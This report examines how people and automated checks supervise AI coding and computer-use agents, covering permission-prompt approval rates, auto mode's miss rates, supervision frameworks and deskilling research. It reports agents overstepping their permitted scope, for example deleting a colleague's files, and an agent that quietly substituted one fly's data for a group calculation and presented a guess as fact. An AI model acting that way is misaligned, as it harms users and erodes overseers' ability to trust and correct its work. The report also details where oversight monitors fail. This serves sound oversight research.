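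Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many are clicking through by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of whether users catch dangerous actions. In this example, a perfect reviewer would refuse only the ten dangerous requests and approve 99.9%, while someone who never read a prompt would approve 100%. People also refuse actions that are safe but unhelpful, so the 300 requests refused at a 97% approval rate could include all ten dangerous ones or none. The planted command is a better test of attention because the right answer is known.

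The same users reject 39% of Claude's plans. Claude usually presents a plan before the main work begins, and the user decides what the agent should do, a kind of decision that users mostly made themselves in Anthropic's session data. The much higher rejection rate suggests that people read plans and have opinions about them. But users reject a plan in Claude Code by choosing "No, keep planning", which covers any request for changes. Nobody planted dangerous steps in these plans, so the 39% shows that people are willing to review an agent's work at this stage but doesn't measure how many dangers they would find.

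### Would people do better on their own work?

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. It says team and enterprise customers who use the automated check submit about 25% more code changes than those who don't. An agent that doesn't wait for a person's approval is more useful to these customers and probably uses more of what Anthropic sells.

The testers also had little at stake. Someone who approved a destructive command in a test environment may have correctly decided that there was nothing to destroy. On their own projects, people would recognise the names of files and servers and have to live with the damage. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of what a developer would catch at work. The gap between the testers and the check is harder to dismiss, because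 people would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous actions to match it.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks and habits. Some of the harm in the manual sessions may also have come from actions that a standing rule allowed without anyone seeing them.

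In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode's check is better than constant approval requests, but noted that it still misses 11% of the dangerous commands and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's broader security claims.

The closest independent experiment produced a much higher catch rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied people from outside the software industry who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond its task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

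Several differences could explain the higher figure. The study took about 11 minutes, so people had little time to tire. The prompts described each action in plain language. More than a third of the requests went too far, which gave people good reason to keep reading. Even so, 12 of the 34 participants let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete.

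Showing people fewer approval prompts did not help them catch dangerous actions in Yan's study. For another 44 participants, a model approved eight harmless actions and sent them the other ten, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked those seven 53.9% of the time. People made the final decision on all seven, so the study doesn't test an automatic check that blocks actions by itself. The result suggests that removing routine requests is not enough to make people refuse the ones that go too far.

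### What developers say they do

Surveys of working developers are consistent with the experiment, although they rely on self-reports. Wu and colleagues asked 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, from reading sensitive files to running destructive commands, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Careful code review can miss a deleted file or an exposed password because these may leave no trace in the finished code.

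Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Seventy percent of them often did so for at least one type of action, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of such problems. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both what they had heard and how freely they approved actions. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven types of action. However, developers who made a habit of inspecting the line-by-line record of code changes tended to pay closer attention to several risky types of action.

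In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Saving attention for risky requests makes sense, but it only works if people notice which ones are risky. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the command even though it was clearly dangerous.

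### What the automated check misses

The 89% figure is for commands that were obviously dangerous. Many real accidents involve an ordinary command that the user didn't want. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee had authorised. In most of these misses, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change is not permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

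Independent researchers Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a far bigger gap in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran three coding agents on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, with requests that were often vague about what the agent could touch. Claude Code's permission check approved 13 of the 24 actions that went outside the permitted scope, Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35, and Codex's approved 78 of 84.

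In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the check allowed it. When the researchers added that only the user's own files could be deleted, the check blocked the same action. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. Once the requests stated the limits, the three checks missed 8% to 26% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents redid the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

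Yang and colleagues didn't test people, so their results don't show that a human reviewer would have done better. But the user would often know the missing facts, such as whose files are whose. That knowledge is probably more useful in the original request than after fifty approval prompts.

Setting limits in advance works only if people commit to them. A third group in Yan's study could write rules to allow, forbid or be asked about each kind of action. They chose to be asked in 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The share of overreaching actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than for the people who reviewed every action one by one.

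### The change of default

The automated check, called auto mode, became available on 24 March, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August. In current versions, interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code start in auto mode on every plan, except in some organisations, such as those with settings for health-privacy law.

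Under the new default, a second model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions to decide which actions to block. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so a persuasive one can't affect its decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user is now on the loop for most actions, supervising the agent without approving each one.

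OpenAI has built a similar feature for Codex, in which a separate agent approves or denies actions that would cross the boundary of the main agent's restricted workspace (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), a guide to configuring Codex, reports that this reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it caught 7% of out-of-scope actions. The gap shows how much a catch rate depends on the actions tested, so Anthropic's 89% may not hold for other actions either.

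Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure carefully themselves rather than rely on the check. It says that someone who already examines every action carefully may be worse off switching to it. Such review is probably different from answering prompts, since a person who sets aside time to examine one database change is not clicking through dozens of requests. That difference could reconcile the advice with the 13.6%, but the August experiment didn't measure reviewers of that kind, so it doesn't show how much they would catch.

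People and automated checks can also share the work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a tool that an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, built before auto mode existed. It approved routine actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a person. In the 10,000-prompt example, a person who saw only what the check had blocked would face about 49 requests, nine of them dangerous. That is nearly one in five, compared with one in a thousand among all the prompts. Yan's results suggest that people may still approve many of the dangerous ones.

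To test whether an employer's reviewers are paying attention, Hsu and colleagues suggest planting harmless but clearly wrong actions among the requests, intercepting them before they run, and counting how many the reviewers catch. They would also look at how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. If the records show that reviewers approve by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as working without step-by-step approval, whatever its settings require. Mitchell and colleagues propose treating missed errors as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, a change of task or more training. They caution that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge staff performance.

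## What does supervising an agent take besides approving its actions?

According to Passi and Singh, a person who supervises an agent effectively needs to know what it can do, see what it is doing, have some control over how it works, and step in before a mistake causes damage. An approval prompt mainly provides the chance to step in, and Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers shows how little that can achieve alone.

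- **Knowledge** is a realistic understanding of the agent's abilities, limits and usual failures, and of the controls available to the user.
- **Observation** means seeing and being able to interpret the agent's intermediate steps, assumptions, sources and tools, as well as its final output.
- **Control** means directing how the agent works, for example by limiting its tools and data, requiring confirmation for some actions or forbidding others.
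- **Intervention** means pausing, redirecting, reversing or shutting down the agent in time to stop errors from compounding.

### Why a pause button needs the other three conditions

An accountant whose agent proposes to record an unexplained $600 payment as office equipment can refuse the entry, but needs a reason to. The reason comes from knowing that agents tend to fill gaps with plausible guesses and seeing that this payment has no invoice. The accountant must also have already limited the agent's power to pay suppliers, or the refusal may come too late. As Zhu and Cai put it, an agent that asks only after an irreversible action is notifying people rather than giving them control.

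Some controls, such as a spending cap, stop an agent even if nobody has noticed a problem, but someone first has to know enough to set the cap at a sensible level.

Passi and Singh find that companies building agents concentrate on intervention and sometimes control, but neglect knowledge and observation. This is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a record of the agent's actions that people can follow.

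### Before the run: limits and a plan

Supervision can start before the agent does anything. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversaw coding agents. They identified four forms of oversight work. Setting limits, which they call "a priori control", and planning the work with the agent both come before the run. The other two are monitoring during the run and review afterwards.

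Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, and they mostly gave agents small tasks. The interviews therefore show which practices exist, but not how common they are or how well they suit today's longer runs. Passi also co-wrote the four-condition framework, so the interviews are not an independent test of it.

Some developers spent a lot of time setting limits for their agents. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another constantly updated a file of standing instructions. Others used the default settings. Several felt they had little control over how an agent worked, including one whose agent had been configured by another team.

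During planning, developers discussed designs with the agent, split large jobs into pieces they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the few most important lines of code themselves. One had learned not to leave the agent alone with a large project, because it would make a technical decision in one part, forget it, and make a different one hours later.

It is usually hard to judge how much to specify in a prompt. Passi and Singh watched a computational biology team argue about this while designing test tasks for agents. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the maximal prompt but cost more to run. The team's supervisor also worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test.

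An employer wouldn't mind if a user's instructions gave the agent the solution, but someone has to spend time writing them. If the instructions are too brief, the agent makes choices that the user would have wanted to make, but writing them in enough detail to rule out every mistake means doing much of the work. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they often couldn't tell in advance how much guidance an agent would need.

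An agent can make mistakes carrying out a good plan. Zhu and Cai point out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch a low-level error, such as a wrong value that the agent later passes to a tool.

### During the run: telling signs

The developers in the interviews rarely watched their agents work. Small tasks finished quickly, so most developers glanced at the activity log or waited for the result. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 40.2% of respondents let agents run with little active monitoring, while 30.8% reviewed changes step by step. The survey also found that 42.1% sometimes read less of the agent's reasoning, or skipped it, because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information.

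Developers looked for indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run, instead of reading everything. One said that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent might start doing things nobody had asked for, and by then it could be hard to correct. Another found that redirecting an agent didn't get it back on track, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

A more useful sign comes from the biology laboratory. In one task, an agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (leg on the ground) or "swing" (leg in the air). The lead researcher checked a plot of the positions of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines move together, an earlier step in the analysis has gone wrong. The researcher was checking a test task, but a user could make the same check in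 seconds while an agent was still working.

Passi and Singh want agent builders to display cues like this one, which people can act on, instead of a scrolling log of everything the agent does. But choosing the cue takes expertise that a general-purpose agent company doesn't have, such as knowledge of how a fly walks.

A run can also look normal when its results are wrong. The programming languages Python and MATLAB number items differently, with Python starting at zero and MATLAB at one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can shift every label by one video frame. Each label then describes the wrong moment, but a supervisor who checks only that the program runs without errors and that the legs alternate on the plot will miss the mistake, because it affects neither.

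Software can also watch for warning signs. *CURA* (2026) describes an alarm for computer-use agents, which operate programs and websites through the screen. When a warning score crosses a threshold, a second model reads the task, the plan, the recent steps and the current screenshot, then either sends the agent a short correction or makes it start again with a new plan. Of the 69 reruns that the system escalated this way, 46 still failed, compared with 2 of the remaining 292 tasks.

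A person could use an alarm this selective to choose which few runs to examine. But when the researchers replayed it on 290 successful runs, it raised false alarms on 46. The supervisor in these tests was a model, so the results don't show whether a person would have understood the problem any better.

### After the run: the fly that stood in for the group

Reviewing finished work is the most familiar form of oversight, and the one the 17 developers discussed most. But a reviewer who looks only at the result can miss a wrong method.

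In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to compare how fruit flies moved when researchers turned a small LED light on and when they turned it off. The researchers had filmed the flies, and tracking software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame. The laboratory calculates the averages for each fly first and then averages those figures across the group.

The agent produced a tidy file with numbers within the team's tolerance, so anyone who checked only the output would have passed it. When the team reviewed how the agent had reached the numbers, they found that it had picked one fly with plenty of labelled data and, in effect, copied that fly's data to represent all the others, instead of doing the calculation for each fly. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group average. The result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong", in a phrase that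 Passi and Singh quote.

An example with invented numbers shows how much luck this involved. Suppose four flies move at 6, 8, 11 and 15 millimetres per second, for an average of 10, and the test accepts any answer within 1 of that. An agent that reports one fly's speed instead of the average passes only if it picks the third fly. Someone who saw only the passing score might trust the agent with the next batch of flies, where the same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer.

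The team also had a reference answer to compare with the agent's. People who use an agent for new work usually don't have one, so they depend even more on knowing how the agent reached its result.

Finding out what an agent did can take longer than the task is worth. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. The researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, producing a log of 7,230 words that would take about 29 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Even then, a reader may not learn why an agent chose a particular tool or why the system changed its approach.

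The useful evidence for checking an agent's work is what it did, such as which data it read and which calculation it ran. Asking the agent to explain itself is quicker but less reliable. Passi and Singh warn that such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

### The shortcuts developers take

Developers have good reasons not to read everything. Agents write a lot of code, and people find it harder to understand code that they didn't write. Each time the agent fixes something, it may also change other parts, so the developer has to review the whole again. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts that developers use to cope:

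- They treat the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it did.
- They take passed tests as proof that the code is correct.
- They skim the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes for anything odd.
- They trust the agent when they don't know the subject themselves.

One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers matched, although two agents can make the same mistake.

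Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Developers also took fewer shortcuts when the stakes were higher. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while another approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. This approach is reasonable if people can tell when a shortcut is unsafe, but it is hard to learn from interviews whether they can.

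### When the tests pass but the code is wrong

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested the second shortcut with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

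Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which there were usable results (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than accept the passed checks, but in 23 of these the extra work was too general to help, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent had to calculate a customer's balance, and its code ignored refunds. A participant could expose this error by entering a $50 charge and a $50 refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Testing a cancelled charge would not expose this error, although it is a sensible test of another requirement.

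In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. They also needed the knowledge to interpret the evidence. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People who often used agents did no better than those who seldom did.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of the gain. Their checks found more of the defects in the second half, even though they didn't check more often. Their confidence was about as high as before, whether or not they had found the defect.

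A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this result is tentative.

The tasks were short and had no real consequences, and one participant admitted trying less hard because of that. Detection ranged from 8% for one defect to 75% for another. The 39% therefore isn't a general rate for programmers, but the study shows that people can make extra checks, feel confident and still miss the error.

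### Which designs help?

Good planning seems to prevent more problems than good controls can correct. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 48 people who supervised agents on live websites. They compared four strategies that differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely they involved the person.

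Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies. But once such an action was visible, these strategies did not improve people's success at correcting it by as much. No strategy was best on every measure of the participants' own experience. Participants' comments suggested that besides having controls, they had to recognise when their judgement was needed. The advantage of planning fits Yang and colleagues' earlier finding that coding agents stayed within their permitted scope once the request stated the limits.

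Experiments with Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising a computer-use agent, measured how well people recognize an agent's errors. Users can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 employees of a large technology company use it. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it. Three users noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The interface gave users plenty of control, but the guess was hard to spot in the long record of the agent's work.

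The researchers then tried three shorter ways of presenting a finished run to 12 people, most of whom had taken part in the first study. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A text summary linked its statements to screenshots. A "specification" listed what a correct answer required and which assumptions the agent had made.

| Format | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
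|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Linked summary | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best but took over two minutes longer per task. Each format came with different tasks, so some of the gap may come from differences in task difficulty. The comments help explain the flowchart's poor result. People often accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable, much as the interviewed developers trusted a sensible plan. A flowchart of the fruit-fly analysis with a box labelled "average the speeds" might also have looked reasonable.

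For the last experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full record and tested this new display with 12 new people. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77%) with the new display and 35 (73%) with the standard one, a difference too small to show a real improvement. They correctly identified wrong answers faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but with so few participants this could be due to chance.

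The new display also made people more confident when they were wrong. Among those who accepted an incorrect answer, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The checklist may have contributed, because it showed a green tick for any requirement the agent recorded as met, even when the agent was wrong.

A list of assumptions is still promising because it shows people choices they might never think to question, but someone has to find those choices. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for automated monitors that look for important decisions an agent didn't mention to the user and point to the evidence for each. Such a monitor would have to find the copied fly in the agent's actions, because the agent might not list it as an assumption.

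Other proposals try to make review easier. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before showing the reviewer all the related changes together, and automating any checks that don't need judgement. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends organising the record of an agent's work by goals and sub-goals instead of by time. In its user study, people who had never experienced a particular kind of failure rated it as less noticeable than those who had.

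Designers can also give people longer to notice a mistake. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer actions that people can reverse, such as saving a draft, doing a trial run or moving a file to the recycle bin. If the accountant's agent saved its entries as drafts, the accountant could correct the $600 entry any time before the books closed.

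## Do people keep the skills that supervision needs?

Experienced people seem to keep most of their skills while they work with AI, at least over a few months, but beginners who let it do the work often don't learn them. There is little evidence, and most of it comes from tools that make suggestions rather than agents that act. These skills matter because a supervisor who spots an agent's mistake usually relies on something learned by doing the job, such as how a fly walks or what a refund does to a customer's balance.

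### Bainbridge's argument

The worry that people will lose the skills they need to supervise automation dates back at least to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discussed industrial plants and aircraft cockpits where a computer ran the process and a person stood by.

The argument starts from the premise that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest, which tends to be the hard part, to the operator. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

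Taking over a process requires more skill than running it normally, because something has usually gone wrong, but skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting. Bainbridge argued that experienced operators may perform like inexperienced ones after spending long enough only watching. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

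Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. The operator also had to judge whether the computer's decisions were good, even though the company had installed it because it made better decisions than the operator. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

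### Which steps apply to AI agents?

The argument about knowledge applies almost unchanged to agents. People who no longer reconcile accounts or fix code themselves get less practice at judging that work. Employers can rely for a while on staff who learned before agents arrived, but the falling share of juniors among Anthropic's technical hires suggests that fewer people may be learning the way those staff did.

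Other steps fit less well. Nobody steers a language model by hand, so the plant operator's fine sense of timing has no counterpart. Most agents, unlike an aircraft in flight, can also be paused while a person thinks, and Bainbridge noted that people without time pressure can be "impressive problem solvers". The extra time doesn't help if the agent has already paid a supplier or deleted a database.

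The problem is also worst with machines that seldom fail. Operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of practice, as Bainbridge acknowledged. Experienced Claude Code users still interrupt their agents regularly, but they will get less of this practice as agents improve.

Agents are in one respect harder to supervise than Bainbridge's computers, which followed rules someone had written down, because the supervisor also has to judge the agent's choice of method.

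### Lost, never learned or out of touch

"Deskilling" covers two different problems, and Bainbridge described a third that is easy to confuse with them. An accountant who stops reconciling accounts by hand may lose the skill, and regular practice is the obvious way to keep it.

A trainee who has only ever approved an agent's entries may never acquire the skill, and a refresher course can't restore a skill the trainee never had. The trainee needs to do some of the work and find out what went wrong.

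An accountant with twenty years' experience who opens the log after the agent has matched 400 transactions has all the relevant skills but doesn't know which matches were guesses. Bainbridge observed that manual operators often came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from an agent also needs time to catch up, as well as a record that is quick to read, and more training can't replace either.

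Staying involved helps people follow events only while they have attention to spare, so doing everything by hand isn't a solution either. Bainbridge cites experiments in which people controlled a single process better manually but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator.

### Doctors who used AI and then worked without it

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared colonoscopies done without it in the three months before its introduction and in the three months after.

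The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the study was not randomised, so changes in the patients or the season could explain part of the drop. The review found no other direct evidence on the question.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

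| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. For both groups, the difference between the first and last phases was small enough to be due to chance. But the less experienced doctors had gained about 17 months of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

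The two studies also measured different situations. The Polish doctors were using AI on some patients during the same months they examined others without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would be little help to people who supervise agents, because, like the Polish doctors, they still have the tool on most days, and they need their own skill when it fails.

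Colonoscopy software also takes over much less of the work than an agent does. It draws a box around a suspicious spot while the doctor still steers the camera and looks at the screen. A supervisor who hands over a whole task gets less practice than the doctor does, so they could lose more skill.

### Learning when AI can do the exercise

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran the clearest experiment on whether AI stops people from acquiring skills in the first place, a randomised trial reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to build two features with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

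The AI group scored 50% on average and the group without AI 67%. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find out why code fails. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic, which published the trial, suspects that the engineers without AI learned more about debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

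Scores depended heavily on how people used the assistant:

| What participants did with AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
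| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who had no AI. But participants chose their own approach, and the ones who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn from the start. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it doesn't show what anyone remembered a month later.

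*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms. The researchers randomly gave some of the lawyers an AI drafting tool and followed everyone for three months. Ninety-one lawyers completed every stage, and the scorers did not know who had used AI (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*). After 90 days, drafts written with the tool were better by 0.38 standard deviations, enough to lift an average lawyer above about 65% of colleagues.

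All the lawyers then reviewed a patent draft without AI. Senior lawyers who had worked with the tool scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who had not. Juniors (less than seven years' experience) showed no average gain, even though the tool had improved their drafts the most. Their scores varied more than those of juniors who had worked without it, with more good results and more poor ones. Autor and colleagues conclude that the tool sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

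The finding about juniors is uncertain. Only 24 of them did the unaided review, and only seven of those had worked without the tool, according to *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary. Google also paid for the trial and supplied the tool. Still, the gap between assisted and unaided work is a practical problem for firms, because a partner can't tell from a polished draft whether the junior has learned anything, and the junior may not know either. Autor warns young professionals about "the illusion of competence" in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

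In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues found a similar gap among 573 consultants who worked on data-science tasks outside their training. Those with ChatGPT scored higher on the tasks, but once they no longer had it, they answered technical questions no better than the others.

Studies over several years have to rely on weaker measures. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) examined 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so relied on signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, users with stronger signs gained slightly less skill than those with weaker signs. The difference was about 18 rating points, or 6% of the average gain. Users who also took part in elite contests that ban AI showed no clear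 loss. Those contests may select people who use AI to practise rather than to avoid practising, but the data can't prove this.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better long-term evidence is scarce. The biggest collections of usage records cover millions of interactions but don't show what anyone learned, while experiments that test learning have had about a thousand participants at most.

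### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument in their August 2026 position paper, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that reliable supervision takes alertness, critical judgement and knowledge of the subject, and that prolonged use of AI weakens all three.

The paper also describes how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate models, and tired supervisors tend to approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim. If developers treat these approvals as a sign of success, later models will produce more confident, skimmable summaries, which are harder to question. This risk is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it.

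The central claim goes beyond the evidence. Some of the research behind it concerns general AI use rather than months of supervising agents, such as brain recordings of people who wrote essays with a chatbot. The senior patent lawyers are a counterexample, since they became better at reviewing drafts on their own after three months of working with AI. The claim seems more convincing for attention, which declines within a session, than for expertise.

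Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies and recommend combining them. Three are meant to protect the supervisor's abilities.

**Practice without AI** means regularly doing the underlying task without it. Bainbridge similarly proposed that people take hands-on control for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator where that was impractical. The Norwegian trial offers indirect support, because the doctors showed no clear loss after they went back to working unaided. But the trial didn't test short practice sessions for people who otherwise keep using AI.

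**Rotation** moves people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of one task. The vigilance experiments support short stints, as does Anthropic's approval experiment, where refusals fell during long sessions. Neither shows that rotation preserves skill. The Polish doctors were already switching between colonoscopies with and without AI, and their detection rate still fell. People who alternate may also need feedback to notice what they have started to miss.

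**Deliberate friction** makes people think before they accept an answer, for example by having them record their own judgement before they see the agent's. Yao describes a study in which doctors reflected more critically when a system's output conflicted with their own assessment. They can only notice such a conflict if they have made an assessment themselves. In another experiment, an AI model that drafted advertisements made experts' work worse, while one that commented on people's own drafts improved the work of non-experts. Both results concern the task at hand and don't show that friction preserves skill over time. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may also resist friction, because early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

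Bainbridge wrote that making the computer fail more often to keep supervisors alert would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors to measure attention. A small number might be enough for that, but supervisors who see them too often could also stop trusting the system.

### Do the old skills still matter?

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody will need it again. The chemical-plant inspector who built a monitoring tool with Claude managed without knowing Python. Anthropic likewise expects that remembering the exact wording of commands will matter less, so its quiz concentrated on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts. But people need those skills to check an agent's work, and the AI group fell furthest behind in debugging. An employer could identify which skills people use to catch the agent's mistakes, and let the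 other skills lapse.

People can also learn from AI. Yao cites research showing that chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. Staff at a call centre who had worked with an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (2026), Brosch, Langer and colleagues randomly gave some of 673 German IT apprentices access to AI. It raised their performance by 26 to 31 percentage points on tasks beyond their training, and immediately afterwards they understood the tasks no less well than apprentices without it.

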